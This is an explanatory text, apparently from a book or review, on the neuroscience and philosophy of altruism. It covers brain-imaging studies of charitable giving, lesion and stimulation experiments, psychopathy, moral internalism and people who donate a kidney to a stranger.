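Nucleus accumbens activity was associated with helping in the rats that freed trapped companions, but with refusing to help in the football fans. The region responds to many things that matter to an animal or a person, so researchers cannot tell from its activity alone whether someone wants to relieve another's suffering or is enjoying it. The football study is also better evidence about rivalry than about strangers in general.

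### Charitable giving and the reward system

Moll and colleagues scanned 19 people as they made anonymous decisions about real charities, with causes ranging from children's rights to nuclear power. In some trials, participants could gain $2 for themselves, and in others they could have $5 sent to a charity, either at no cost or by giving up $2. Both earning money and donating activated the midbrain and the ventral striatum, a region that includes the nucleus accumbens and receives dopamine from midbrain cells. Donating activated the ventral striatum more than earning did. It also activated the subgenual area, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, which other researchers had found active when people looked at their own babies or romantic partners.

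This last result fits Churchland's view that concern for others grew out of attachment, but doesn't establish it. The participants were not looking at babies, and a brain region can take part in both activities without attachment being involved in both.

In *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations* (2007), William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart tried to separate two reasons why giving might feel good. Economists call the motive "pure altruism" if a person gets satisfaction from a charity having more money, wherever it comes from, and "warm glow" if she gets satisfaction from making the gift herself. When someone else decides on the transfer, only pure altruism should give her satisfaction.

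Experimenters gave 19 women $100 each and showed them possible transfers between their own account and a local food bank's. The women could accept or reject half of these, and the other half were compulsory, like a tax. At the end, the experimenters carried out one transfer of each kind, chosen at random, without learning what the women had decided.

Harbaugh and colleagues scanned 19 women and found that activity in the ventral striatum rose both when a woman gained money and when a food bank gained money in a compulsory transfer. They then used the responses to compulsory transfers to predict voluntary giving. The ten women who had responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own agreed to 58 per cent of the transfers that would cost them money, while the other nine agreed to 31 per cent. This is better evidence than activity during giving, because the researchers measured the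 response when the women had nothing to decide.

The women also showed more activity in parts of the striatum when transfers were voluntary, and said they were more satisfied. Harbaugh and colleagues took this as a sign of warm glow. But the comparison included transfers that the women had refused, and they refused 55 per cent of those that would have cost them money. People may simply like having a choice. Earlier experiments found that reward regions respond more strongly to outcomes that people bring about themselves, even when nobody else benefits.

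Later studies have found less consistent responses to a charity's gains:

- **Adolescents and young adults.** Spaans, Peters and Crone (2020), in *Neural reward related-reactions to monetar gains for self and charity*, scanned 160 people aged 11 to 21. The nucleus accumbens responded when participants gained money, alone or together with a charity, but on average it did not respond when only the charity gained. In this experiment the charity gained at the participant's expense, which may have cancelled out any pleasure. Those who responded more to the charity's gain did donate more afterwards.
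- **A smaller study with a similar task.** In *Neural reward-related reactions to monetary gains for self and charity*, people who reported more empathic concern responded more strongly to the charity's gain, but the response did not predict how much they donated.
- **Parents and strangers.** *A Domain-General Developmental “Do-GooD” Network Model of Prosocial Cognition in Adolescence* reviews an experiment with 142 people aged 8 to 19, whose nucleus accumbens responded more to a parent's gain than to a stranger's. This is what one would expect from social discounting.
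- **Donating compared with a control task.** In *Early life adversity shapes neural and behavioural responses to oxytocin*, published in 2026, more than 50 people showed extra activity in the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex when donating. No part of the striatum passed the statistical threshold.

By contrast, the 2023 study *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* reports replicating the earlier reward findings, but it compared giving with resting. Almost any decision would activate some of the same regions, so the comparison is a weak test of whether helping others is rewarding.

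### If giving feels good, is it selfish?

An egoist may see these results as proof that donors are paying for a pleasant feeling. Joseph Butler answered a version of this argument in sermons published in 1726. He argued that people can take pleasure in getting something only if they already want it. Someone who does not care whether the hungry eat will feel nothing when he hears that a food bank has received a large donation. If the same news pleases a woman, her pleasure is a sign that she wanted hungry people to have food, and it does not show that she wanted the pleasure instead.

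Butler's argument shows that pleasure can depend on a desire for something else, but not that this other desire is ultimate. Elliott Sober points out that a person might want food only because eating brings pleasure. Similarly, someone might have come to want the hungry fed only because he enjoys seeing it happen.

The egoist can also appeal to warm glow and reply that perhaps the donor's pleasure comes from being generous, not from anyone being fed. Butler's argument would still apply, but the desire behind her pleasure would be a desire to be a generous person, which is about herself. Compulsory transfers help here, because a woman can't congratulate herself on a gift she did not choose to make. Her brain's response to them parallels what Batson found when he tested self-reward.

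Even so, "pure altruism" in the economists' sense is not psychological altruism. A woman could get satisfaction from the food bank's income because she dislikes seeing beggars on her street. In *Concerns with attempts by neuroeconomics to answer the philosophical question*, Mukherjee (2013) notes that feeding the poor also benefits everyone who values living in a society where the poor are fed. A response in the striatum is consistent with either of these motives, and with wanting the hungry to eat for their own sake.

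Giving has other sources of pleasure. In *Neural asymmetry in aligning with generous versus selfish descriptive norms*, Díaz-Gutiérrez, Boone and colleagues (2024) told participants how much other people had donated. The more closely participants followed a selfish example, the less active their ventral striatum was. The researchers suggest that people find it rewarding to feel connected to others, and that copying selfish people does not provide this feeling.

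### Reverse inference

The egoist's argument from brain scans is an example of reverse inference, in which someone reasons backwards from activity in a region to a mental state. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack showed in 2006 how to assess such inferences with Bayes' theorem. For a donor whose striatum responds when she gives, the probability that her motive is egoistic is

P(egoistic | response) = P(response | egoistic) × P(egoistic) / P(response)

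Suppose that 100 of 200 donors give only for their own pleasure and the other 100 give out of concern for the recipient. The striatum responds in 90 of the pleasure-seekers. It also responds in 80 of the concerned donors, because they are glad that someone they care about is better off. Of the 170 donors who show the response, 90 are pleasure-seekers, so seeing it raises the probability of an egoistic motive only from 50 to 53 per cent. If only 10 of the concerned donors had shown the response, the probability would have risen to 90 per cent.

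These numbers are invented, but they show that an egoist needs evidence that concerned donors rarely have the response. Butler's argument gives a reason to expect that they often do. The same problem affects more flattering inferences. Activity in the anterior insula does not prove that someone feels another's pain, because the insula is active in a very wide range of tasks.

### Does generosity require self-control?

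Scans may be more useful for studying how people reach generous decisions. Two accounts of this process make different predictions. According to the override account, people start with a selfish impulse and must control it to be generous. Researchers associate this control with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer surface of the frontal lobes, which is active when people keep a rule in mind or resist temptation. According to the valuation account, generous people already value the other person's welfare, so they may have little temptation to resist.

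| | Override | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger gains, and the participant has no choice | Little response in reward regions | A response in reward regions |
| The participant gives up money for a stranger | More activity in control regions than when keeping it | Activity in value regions rises with the stranger's gain |
| Generous people compared with others | Stronger activity in control regions | Stronger response to the stranger's gain |

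Some evidence suggests that altruism can involve overriding selfish impulses. Orui and colleagues cite five studies in which the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active during altruistic decisions, which they interpret as control over selfish impulses. In one of these studies, people who had trained in compassion became more generous if the training strengthened the connection between this region and the nucleus accumbens. Moll and colleagues also found that people took longer over decisions that cost them money.

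But a slow decision doesn't always indicate a struggle. Suppose someone values a stranger's dollar at 30 cents of her own and can either keep $10 or let the stranger have $35. The $35 is worth $10.50 to her, so the options are almost equal and she decides slowly. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at 60 cents values the gift at $21 and decides quickly. Neither has to suppress an impulse. In 2015, Cendri Hutcherson and colleagues developed a computational model of this kind that reproduced people's choices, decision times and brain responses without a separate system for self-control. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex may also be more active simply because a close decision requires more calculation.

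In *Value Computations in Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Charitable Decision Making* (2010), Todd Hare and colleagues found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the value people placed on a donation. *Neurocomputational mechanisms at play when weighing concerns for extrinsic rewards* (2019) found more activity there when participants accepted a loss so that a charity they approved of would gain. The activity also rose with the amount the charity received. The study found no such effect for an organisation they disapproved of.

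These results fit the valuation account, but they do not rule out override, because self-control may already have changed how much people value each option by the time they choose. People's responses when they have nothing to decide distinguish the accounts better. Harbaugh and colleagues found the responses that valuation predicts, so their evidence favours it, at least for gifts to a food bank that people think well of. The weaker response in the experiment with parents suggests that many people value a stranger's gain only a little, so they might need self-control to make a large sacrifice for one. Researchers have compared the two accounts in people who gave a kidney to a stranger. They have also studied people with brain damage and used brain stimulation to test whether generosity depends on these regions.

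### Can connections between regions reveal a motive?

In 2016, Hein and colleagues tried to identify people's motives from how brain regions influence each other. They assigned participants to two groups. In the empathy group, 18 people repeatedly watched a partner receive painful shocks. In the reciprocity group, 16 people had a partner who gave up money to spare them shocks. Everyone then divided money with this first partner and with a neutral one. Both groups were more generous to the first partner, by about the same amount, so the researchers could not infer motives from these choices.

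The strength of activity in each region did not distinguish the groups either, even when the researchers used a very lenient statistical threshold. They then used a model to estimate how strongly the anterior insula, anterior cingulate cortex and ventral striatum influenced one another. The insula had a stronger influence on the striatum in the reciprocity group than in the other group. A computer program used these estimates to assign participants to the correct group about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

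The University of Zurich described this as identifying motives "with high accuracy", which is too strong for an experiment with 34 people. The program classified about 23 of them correctly, where guessing would have produced 17, which suggests that the patterns contain some information about motives. Researchers would need to test new participants, and produce the same motives in other ways, to show that the program was detecting empathy and not some other effect of watching someone receive shocks. More importantly for the debate over egoism, the experiment separated empathy from reciprocity but did not test whether people moved by empathy wanted to help their partner or to relieve their own distress.

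The researchers also found that empathy made selfish people more generous, while reciprocity did not. The reverse was true of people who were already generous. If these findings hold up, an appeal that works on one potential donor may have little effect on another.

### Small samples and flexible analysis

Many of the best-known results came from fewer than 20 people. Samples this small have low statistical power, meaning a low probability of detecting a real effect. Suppose the true correlation between people's generosity and their striatal response to a charity's gain is 0.3. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, an experiment with 19 participants would detect it about a quarter of the time, and one with 160 about 97 per cent of the time. Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they do detect. With 19 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant, so every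 significant result in the expected direction would overstate the true figure of 0.3 by at least half.

Choosing where to look in the brain can exaggerate an effect further. Moll and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.87 between people's voluntary work and activity in the anterior prefrontal cortex. They took this figure from the point where the correlation was strongest, and the strongest of thousands of correlations is usually partly due to chance. They concluded that the region plays a key role in altruism outside the laboratory, but 19 people's descriptions of their own volunteering are weak evidence for that.

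Researchers also have to decide how to correct for head movement, how much to blur the images and where a region begins and ends. In a study published in 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making gambles. The teams tested nine hypotheses about the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, ventral striatum and amygdala, and no two teams analysed the data in the same way. For five of the hypotheses, about a fifth to two-fifths of the teams reported a significant effect. A team that tried several reasonable analyses and published only the one that produced a significant effect could therefore report a result that most other teams would not find.

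Orui and colleagues did not combine effect sizes, check for publication bias or formally assess study quality, so the number of papers that mention a region is only a rough guide. The most secure finding is that the anterior insula and cingulate cortex respond to other people's pain, because it recurs across the studies in a meta-analysis. The link between the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the value of a donation is also fairly well supported, since several teams have found it with different tasks. The average result among 160 adolescents and young adults makes it less certain that most people's reward regions respond to a charity's gain. The evidence that the strength of this response predicts giving is mixed but more promising. Orui and colleagues add that most effects in the field are modest tendencies across groups. A transplant team therefore could not use a scan to find out whether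 David cared about his recipient.

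## Brain damage, brain stimulation and psychopathy

Scans can't show whether people would give less without activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, since that activity may only reflect a choice already made elsewhere in the brain. Brain damage provides a better test. If people with damage to one region help less than otherwise similar people, that region probably contributes to helping. Stimulation can be better still, because researchers can change activity in a healthy brain for a few minutes and compare the same person's choices with and without stimulation.

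Evidence from brain damage has its own problems. Patients with an injury in just the right place are rare, and the rest of the brain may adapt. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* describes a patient with amygdala damage from very early in life who could not recognise fear in faces, although people whose amygdala is damaged later usually can. Damage in one place can also alter activity elsewhere. In *The Basolateral Amygdalae and Frontotemporal Network Functions for Threat Perception*, five people with damage to part of the amygdala looked at threatening faces and bodies in a scanner. Compared with 12 healthy people, they had less activity in the temporal pole and more in the medial prefrontal cortex. If such patients are less generous, the cause may be partly in a region that their disease did not damage.

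### Working for a stranger after ventromedial damage

Most earlier studies of ventromedial damage had fewer than ten patients. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, tested 25 patients, most of whom had survived a bleed around the brain. They compared these patients with 40 healthy people and with 15 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain. The second comparison helps separate the effects of ventromedial damage from the tiredness or apathy that any brain injury might cause.

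Each participant briefly met a stranger, seeing only a gloved hand that waved from behind a door. They then made 150 choices between resting, which always earned one credit, and squeezing a handle for between two and ten credits. The squeeze took 30 to 70 per cent of the participant's maximum strength. In half of the trials the credits were for the participant, and in the other half they were for the stranger, who would never know where the money came from. (The stranger was working with the experimenters, but no participant reported suspecting that the choices had no effect on anyone.) In a dictator game, a person who keeps more money might care less about others or want money more. Here, working for the stranger took effort and at most some time, but none of the participant's money, so wanting money more would not explain working less for the stranger.

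Patients with ventromedial damage earned about a quarter less for the stranger than either comparison group did, but roughly as much for themselves. To find out why, Lockwood and colleagues fitted a model in which effort reduces the value of a reward:

value = R − KE²

R is the reward, E is the effort and K measures how steeply a person discounts a reward as the effort required increases. Each participant had one K for their own rewards and another for the stranger's. Everyone tended to discount the stranger's rewards more steeply than their own. But K for the stranger's rewards was about 2.2 times as high in patients with ventromedial damage as in patients with damage elsewhere, while K for their own rewards was almost identical in the two groups.

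Suppose, for example, that a certain squeeze lowers the value of an offer by 3 credits for someone in the comparison group. An offer of 6 credits for the stranger is then worth 3, so the person chooses it over the single credit for resting. For a patient whose K is 2.2 times as high, the same squeeze lowers the value by 6.6 credits, so the patient rests because the offer is worth less than nothing.

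The patients also tried less hard after they had agreed to help. They reached the required force in 95 per cent of trials when they worked for themselves, but in only 87 per cent when they worked for the stranger. Healthy people succeeded about 97 per cent of the time in both cases. Lockwood and colleagues call the patients' behaviour "superficial prosociality", meaning that they sometimes decided to help but did not use enough force.

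Damage to the inner surface of the region, including the subgenual area that was active when Moll's volunteers donated, was associated with less willingness to work for the stranger. Damage further to the side was associated with more willingness than other ventromedial patients showed. These findings about location are less reliable than the comparison between groups, because they divide 25 patients into smaller sets and the boundaries between these areas vary from person to person.

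The result is strong evidence that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex affects how heavily people weigh a stranger's gain against their own effort. This fits the valuation account of generosity better than the account in which people must override a selfish impulse. But the word "necessary" in the paper's title is too strong, because the patients still chose to work for the stranger in many trials. The study wasn't preregistered, and it doesn't identify which motive had weakened. It could have been concern for the stranger, a sense of fairness, or a wish to make a good impression on the experimenters.

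### Two conflicting results from the amygdala

Fewer than 150 people in the world are known to have Urbach-Wiethe disease, a genetic condition in which parts of the brain slowly calcify. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *How does our brain regulate generosity?*, an unusually large group of them lives in Namaqualand, in northern South Africa. In this group, the damage is largely confined to the basolateral amygdala, a part of the amygdala that animals use to learn the consequences of their actions.

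In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) asked five women from this group and 16 healthy women from similar backgrounds to share money. Each woman placed eight people on a scale of social distance from 1 to 100, with a random stranger at 100. She could not include relatives or anyone in her household. In each round she received 200 rand, about 11 US dollars, and decided how much to give to one of the eight.

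On average, the patients gave about as much as the healthy women to the person they were closest to, but their giving fell much more sharply with social distance. Lüpken (2025), in *The (In)Stability of Social Preferences*, also reports that four of the patients discounted more steeply than the comparison group, but the fifth gave almost nothing to anyone, including her best friend. Her discount rate k was nevertheless low, because her giving started near zero and had little room to fall.

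An earlier experiment with patients from the same population had suggested the opposite. In *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues (2013) had the patients play the investor in a trust game like the one in the oxytocin experiments. The patients invested nearly twice as much in strangers as healthy people did. They did not expect to get more back or think people more trustworthy, and they took no unusual risks when nobody else was involved. Van Honk and colleagues therefore concluded that the patients were not investing for profit.

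In Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, Kalenscher proposes that both results could be right because the basolateral amygdala helps people weigh their own interests against other people's to suit the situation. Without it, they fall back on simple habits. In a trust game, the habit might be to trust. When sharing money, it is to keep it, except with someone so close that helping comes automatically. The same idea could explain a third finding, from *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, 2022). Healthy people often judged that one person should be sacrificed to save many, but the patients refused even when thousands of lives were at stake, perhaps because they were following a rule against killing learned in childhood.

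This explanation fits all three results, but only by assuming a different habit for each task after the results are known. If the patients had been generous with their 200 rand, one could have called sharing the habit. A better test would first establish people's habits, for example by making healthy people from the same villages decide in two seconds, and then check whether the patients choose the same way when they have plenty of time. In the 2025 experiment, the patients also responded to social distance more strongly than the healthy women did, so Kalenscher is wrong to suggest that they were insensitive to their social situation.

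The evidence for unusual generosity is also thin, so there is less to reconcile. Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues (2019), in *The human basolateral amygdala is indispensable for social experiential learning*, note that the 2013 result came from three patients. They tested five patients and 17 healthy people in a trust game of 52 rounds with one generous partner and one selfish one. The healthy people learned the difference and sent an average of 7.5 units to the generous partner and 4.1 to the selfish one, while the patients sent 5.3 and 5.2. The patients were slightly less generous overall and lacked the ability to adjust to each partner's behavior. The 2025 paper nonetheless cites this experiment as evidence of extreme altruism.

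Sending money in a trust game is a poor measure of altruism. *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage* found that patients with ventromedial damage also invested more than healthy people, but similar patients worked less for a stranger in Lockwood's experiment. An investor who doesn't consider how little he is likely to get back will look generous without wanting to benefit anyone. Van Honk and colleagues found something similar in their patients, who expected modest returns but did not invest accordingly.

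Most plausibly, damage to the basolateral amygdala makes people worse at using what they know about a partner, so they give more when suspicion would normally limit their giving. The 2025 experiment is the better guide to generosity because it removed any prospect of a return. But its conclusion depends on four women, and Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, raised the possibility that the disease does not show the effects of losing the amygdala alone. The disease is lifelong, and its effects on behaviour may come partly from how the brain developed around the damage.

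### Stimulating two regions in step

Researchers can pass a weak alternating current through a healthy volunteer's scalp, which may make groups of neurons fire in time with the current. In an earlier study, Hu, Ruff and others had recorded people's brain waves as they divided money with another person. Fast rhythms called gamma waves were more closely synchronised between a frontal and a parietal region in people who made more altruistic choices, at least when they were worse off than the other person. Hu, Moisa and Ruff tried to produce this synchrony with an alternating current in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* (2026).

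They stimulated both regions in step while 49 students in Zurich divided money with anonymous partners, and analysed the choices of 44. Each student made 540 decisions under three conditions: gamma stimulation at 72 cycles per second, alpha stimulation at 12 cycles per second, and a sham in which the current came on for only two seconds at a time. The alpha condition tested whether any effect depended on the rhythm rather than on the current alone. In the about 312 decisions that counted, one option gave the partner more and the student less. In some of these, the student would end up with less than the partner under either option, and in others with more.

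The table shows how often students chose the more altruistic option.

| | Gamma | Alpha | Sham |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 16% | 14% | 15% |
| Student worse off than partner | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Student better off than partner | 20% | 19% | 20% |

Gamma stimulation thus produced one or two more altruistic choices in every hundred. This increase is small, though Hu and colleagues call it a substantial enhancement, and the statistical evidence for it is borderline. The main comparisons were significant (p = 0.032 against alpha and 0.028 against sham) in one-tailed tests, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction. The 95 per cent confidence intervals include zero. The effect seems to come from decisions in which the student was worse off, where it was about 0.3 standard deviations, but the difference between the two kinds of decision was not significant.

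Hu and colleagues analysed the choices with a computational model in which a student values an option by adding up both people's payoffs, with a weight ω on the partner's and 1 − ω on their own. The average ω was 0.13 under alpha and sham stimulation and 0.15 under gamma. With a weight of 0.13, a student would give up one token only if the partner gained at least 6.7, and with 0.15 at least 5.7. Models in which stimulation made choices more erratic, or in which students also cared about the total payoff, fit the data less well. The extra altruistic choices therefore seem to reflect a small increase in how much the partner's payoff mattered to students, rather than more erratic choices.

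Whether synchrony caused the increase is less certain, because nobody recorded brain activity during the stimulation. Even if it did, that would not establish Hu and colleagues' claim that synchrony is "necessary" for altruism, just as coffee can make someone more talkative without being necessary for conversation. An independent team would need to repeat the experiment with two-tailed tests and more people before anyone relies heavily on a difference of this size.

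### Does judging an act right bring a motive to do it?

In all of these experiments, people chose how much to do for someone else, but nobody asked them what they thought they ought to do. Philosophers who study moral motivation want to know how such judgments are connected to what people choose. For example, if a woman reads about kidney donation and sincerely concludes that she ought to volunteer, must she feel at least some motivation to do it?

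Motivational internalists answer yes. They think a moral judgement by its nature brings some motivation, though fear or laziness may outweigh it. If the woman felt no motivation at all to donate, an internalist would doubt that she really thought she ought to. Motivational externalists answer no. They think a moral judgement motivates people only with the help of something else, such as a desire to do what is right. Most people have such a desire, so judgement and motivation usually go together, but someone could lack it and still know what is right. Philosophers call this imagined person an amoralist.

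The philosopher Michael Smith argued for internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). When good people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. Externalists have to explain this by saying that good people want, above all, to do whatever is right. Smith objected that this would make good people care about the wrong thing. A good person who comes to believe that she should help a stranger wants to help for the stranger's sake, not just because it is right. Externalists can reply that a person may want both to help the stranger and to do what is right, and that the general wish to do right is useful when she is unsure what is right.

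Smith also showed why the dispute matters for theories of motivation. Three claims are each plausible, but they cannot all be true:

- Moral judgements are beliefs about what is right.
- Moral judgements necessarily bring some motivation.
- Beliefs bring motivation only together with a desire that the person has independently of them.

Externalists give up the second claim. Others give up the first and say that moral judgements express attitudes more like desires. The third claim comes from Hume, and philosophers in Kant's tradition reject it.

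### Roskies's argument from brain damage

Internalists say the connection between moral judgement and motivation is necessary, so they would be refuted by a single real amoralist, someone who makes moral judgements but isn't motivated by them. The philosopher and neuroscientist Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that such people exist and have ventromedial damage. Her main example is a patient known as EVR. Surgeons removed a tumour from the underside of his frontal lobes when he was 35. His intelligence and memory remained excellent, but he lost his job and his savings, and two marriages failed. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio found that he still performed well on standard tests of moral reasoning and could say what people should do in difficult social situations.

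Roskies then needed evidence that such patients are not motivated by their moral judgements. She cited their behaviour and their skin conductance, which normally rises during emotion because people sweat slightly more. Damasio and colleagues had found that patients with ventromedial damage lacked this response when they looked at disturbing pictures. Roskies took the response as a sign of motivation, and concluded that the patients make ordinary moral judgements without being motivated by them at all.

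One reply is that the patients are not making genuine moral judgements. When EVR says that stealing is wrong, he may mean only that other people call it wrong, much as an atheist can say which foods a religion forbids. Roskies answers that EVR learned moral language normally, decades before his operation, and that damage to this region does not usually destroy people's knowledge of what words mean. The reply is also circular if its only evidence is that EVR's judgements do not motivate him.

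Some independent evidence suggests that ventromedial damage alters moral judgement. Lockwood and colleagues cite studies in which patients with this damage were unusually willing to endorse harming one person to save several, and judged harmful intentions abnormally. This weakens Roskies's claim that their judgement is intact. But unusual moral opinions are still moral opinions, so someone who sincerely thought it right to sacrifice one person for five, and felt no inclination to do it, would be as much a problem for internalism as someone with ordinary views who felt no inclination to act on them.

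A stronger reply is that the patients' motivation is only weakened. Skin conductance measures bodily arousal, and people do many things they think right, such as returning a library book, with little arousal. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett and the psychologist Cordelia Fine also pointed out that the patients' skin responses were missing when they looked at the pictures passively but not when they had to talk about them. Lockwood's experiment supports this reply. The patients discounted a stranger's reward more steeply, but they often worked for it. Internalism requires only some motivation, so Roskies would need patients with none to refute it.

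Lockwood's results also challenge one version of internalism. Smith held that a moral judgement must motivate a person only if that person is practically rational, so a depressed person who lacks motivation is no counterexample. EVR seems to fit this exception, since he managed his own affairs as badly as his obligations. But the patients in the 2024 study were as willing as other people to work for their own rewards. If they had lost a general ability to act on their judgements, they should have earned less for themselves too. However, squeezing a handle for a few credits is much simpler than running a business, so the deficit may show only in complicated decisions. Internalists could instead say that failing to act on one's moral judgements is itself irrational, but as Roskies observed, that would make their claim true by definition.

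None of this evidence settles the dispute, because nobody measured judgement and motivation in the same choice. Experimenters could ask patients before each offer whether they ought to work for the stranger. If the patients worked no more often after saying yes than after saying no, externalists would have much better evidence than they have now. If they worked even slightly more often after saying yes, they would not be amoralists.

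### Psychopathy: understanding without concern?

Psychopaths seem to be more promising candidates for amoralists. Psychologists use the term "psychopath" for people who are callous, manipulative and impulsive and feel little guilt. Most researchers assess psychopathy with Robert Hare's revised Psychopathy Checklist, on which an interviewer scores 20 traits from 0 to 2. The usual threshold in North America is a total of 30 or more. Researchers have described people who give a kidney to a stranger as the opposite of psychopaths, partly because of differences in the amygdala.

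A psychopath might be indifferent to other people because he doesn't understand what is wrong with hurting them, or he might understand and not care. In 1995, James Blair tested this understanding by asking ten psychopathic and ten other inmates of British secure hospitals about children breaking rules. Most people distinguish moral rules from conventions. They say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. The psychopaths tended not to make this distinction. Unexpectedly, they treated conventions as if they were moral rules, possibly because inmates who hope for release have a good reason to condemn all rule-breaking.

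Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl addressed this problem in 2012. They told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to pick out which, so that a prisoner could not look good by condemning everything. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, but scores on some groups of traits did. In a 2010 paper called *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people do. Their results support the first half of the title, but the experiment collected judgements and did not measure whether the offenders cared.

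A 2018 meta-analysis by Jared Marshall and colleagues found that people with higher psychopathy scores differed only slightly in their moral judgements. A severe failure of moral understanding is therefore unlikely to be what makes psychopaths different. However, the tests show only that psychopaths can sort acts correctly, and they might still lack a deeper grasp of why cruelty matters.

The evidence for reduced concern is better but also flawed. The checklist scores callousness and lack of guilt, so researchers who select people with high scores are bound to find callous people. It is more informative to ask whether these people are unable to respond to others or simply don't do so unprompted. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed psychopathic offenders films of one hand caressing or striking another. The offenders had less activity than other people in brain regions that respond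 when a person is touched in the same way. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. If that result is right, psychopaths may have more capacity for empathy than they use, although sharing a person's sensation is not the same as caring about that person.

Claims about the psychopathic brain are less certain. *The Amygdala and Politics*, a recent review, describes the relationship between the amygdala and psychopathy as complex and says it needs further study. In 2021, Jarkko Jalava and colleagues compared reviews of structural brain scans with the original studies and found that the reviews had left out a disproportionate share of the negative results. The reviews therefore make differences in psychopaths' brains seem more consistent than they are. In 2020, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths had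 also found little support for the common belief that people with high scores on the psychopathy checklist have no conscience.

Many psychopaths can tell right from wrong in a test, and many care less than other people about those they hurt. But caring less, like the ventromedial patients' reduced effort, is a matter of degree. Nobody has shown that any psychopath is an amoralist of the kind externalists describe, who makes sincere moral judgements and has no motivation to act on them.

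### Acting from duty: Hume and Kant

Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone. On his view, a woman can work out by reason that her kidney would save a stranger, but she will act on this only if she wants something that saving the stranger would achieve. Humeans think that even a person who acts from duty has a desire to do her duty. Kant thought that reason could move people by itself. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagined a man whose own sorrow has left him unmoved by other people's troubles. The man still helps them, because he recognises that he should, and Kant thought that only then did his helping have real moral worth. Thomas Nagel later argued, in this tradition, that another person's need can itself be a reason to help.

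Evidence from ventromedial damage seems to support Hume's view. EVR could reason about morality but conducted his life badly, and the patients in the 2024 study understood the offers well but valued the stranger's reward less. In a 2010 survey, Timothy Schroeder, Roskies and Shaun Nichols argued that if moral reasoning can move people without desire, as the Kantian view holds, then the parts of the brain that reason should have some route to the parts that control movement that does not depend on the reward system. But most of what neuroscientists know about voluntary action suggests that the reward system is heavily involved.

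Kantians have a good answer to this, because Kant thought that duty involves a feeling of respect for the moral law, and that reason itself produces this feeling. A Kantian can therefore accept that a moral judgement has to engage the brain's valuation system before anyone acts on it. The disagreement is about whether the judgement can create a new motive there or only direct an existing desire, and activity in the valuation system would look much the same either way. Damage to the system also doesn't show that reason never controlled action, since the damage could stop a person from acting on moral judgements even if reason had controlled their actions before.

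Kennett argued in 2002 that psychopathy does not favour Hume either. If empathy were the source of moral motivation, autistic people who find it hard to read others' feelings should be as indifferent to those feelings as psychopaths are. Many are instead unusually conscientious, and Kennett suggested that they are moved by respect for reasons, which psychopaths lack. But autistic people may have trouble working out what others feel and still care once they know. Hu and colleagues, summarising recent research, say that autistic people are not inherently less altruistic and that their difficulties often come from interpreting social cues. A Humean can then say that autistic people have the desire psychopaths lack.

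A promise could help to distinguish the two views. Patients with ventromedial damage could first promise the stranger that they would accept every offer above a certain size. Keeping the promise would be a matter of duty, whatever they felt about the stranger's reward. If they kept it as reliably as healthy people did, their sense of duty would not depend on the process that the damage had weakened. If they broke it more often, duty would seem to depend on the same process as concern, which Humeans would expect and Kantians could still accept.

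## People who gave a kidney to a stranger

Patients with ventromedial damage worked less than other people for a stranger's reward. People who give a kidney to a stranger, as David did, do far more for strangers than almost anyone else, and more than an experimenter could ethically ask of a volunteer. The donor has an operation that she does not medically need. She does not choose the recipient, so she cannot be favouring a relative or friend, and she receives no payment and can expect no favour in return. Kalenscher (2017) argued in a commentary that kin selection and reciprocity therefore cannot explain these donors' motives.

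Donors are also unlikely to be motivated by a wish for approval, since they often meet with scepticism and even derision. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) asked 100 people how often various acts should happen in an ideal world. The respondents thought that giving a kidney to a stranger should happen less often than everyday favours such as holding a door open.

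Donors rarely die from the operation. Allan Massie and colleagues reported in 2024 that fewer than one in 10,000 Americans who donated a kidney between 2013 and 2022 died within 90 days of surgery. The longer-term risk of kidney failure is larger. In 2014, Abimereki Muzaale and colleagues estimated that about 31 in every 10,000 donors developed kidney failure within 15 years, compared with about 4 in 10,000 equally healthy people who had not donated. Donors also go through months of tests and a painful recovery.

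Very few people give a kidney to a stranger. In 2017, 258 of the 5,812 living kidney donors in the United States did so. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) reports 473 such donors for 2021, fewer than two for every million adults. In the same year, 4,905 Americans died while waiting for a kidney.

### Responses to other people's fear and pain

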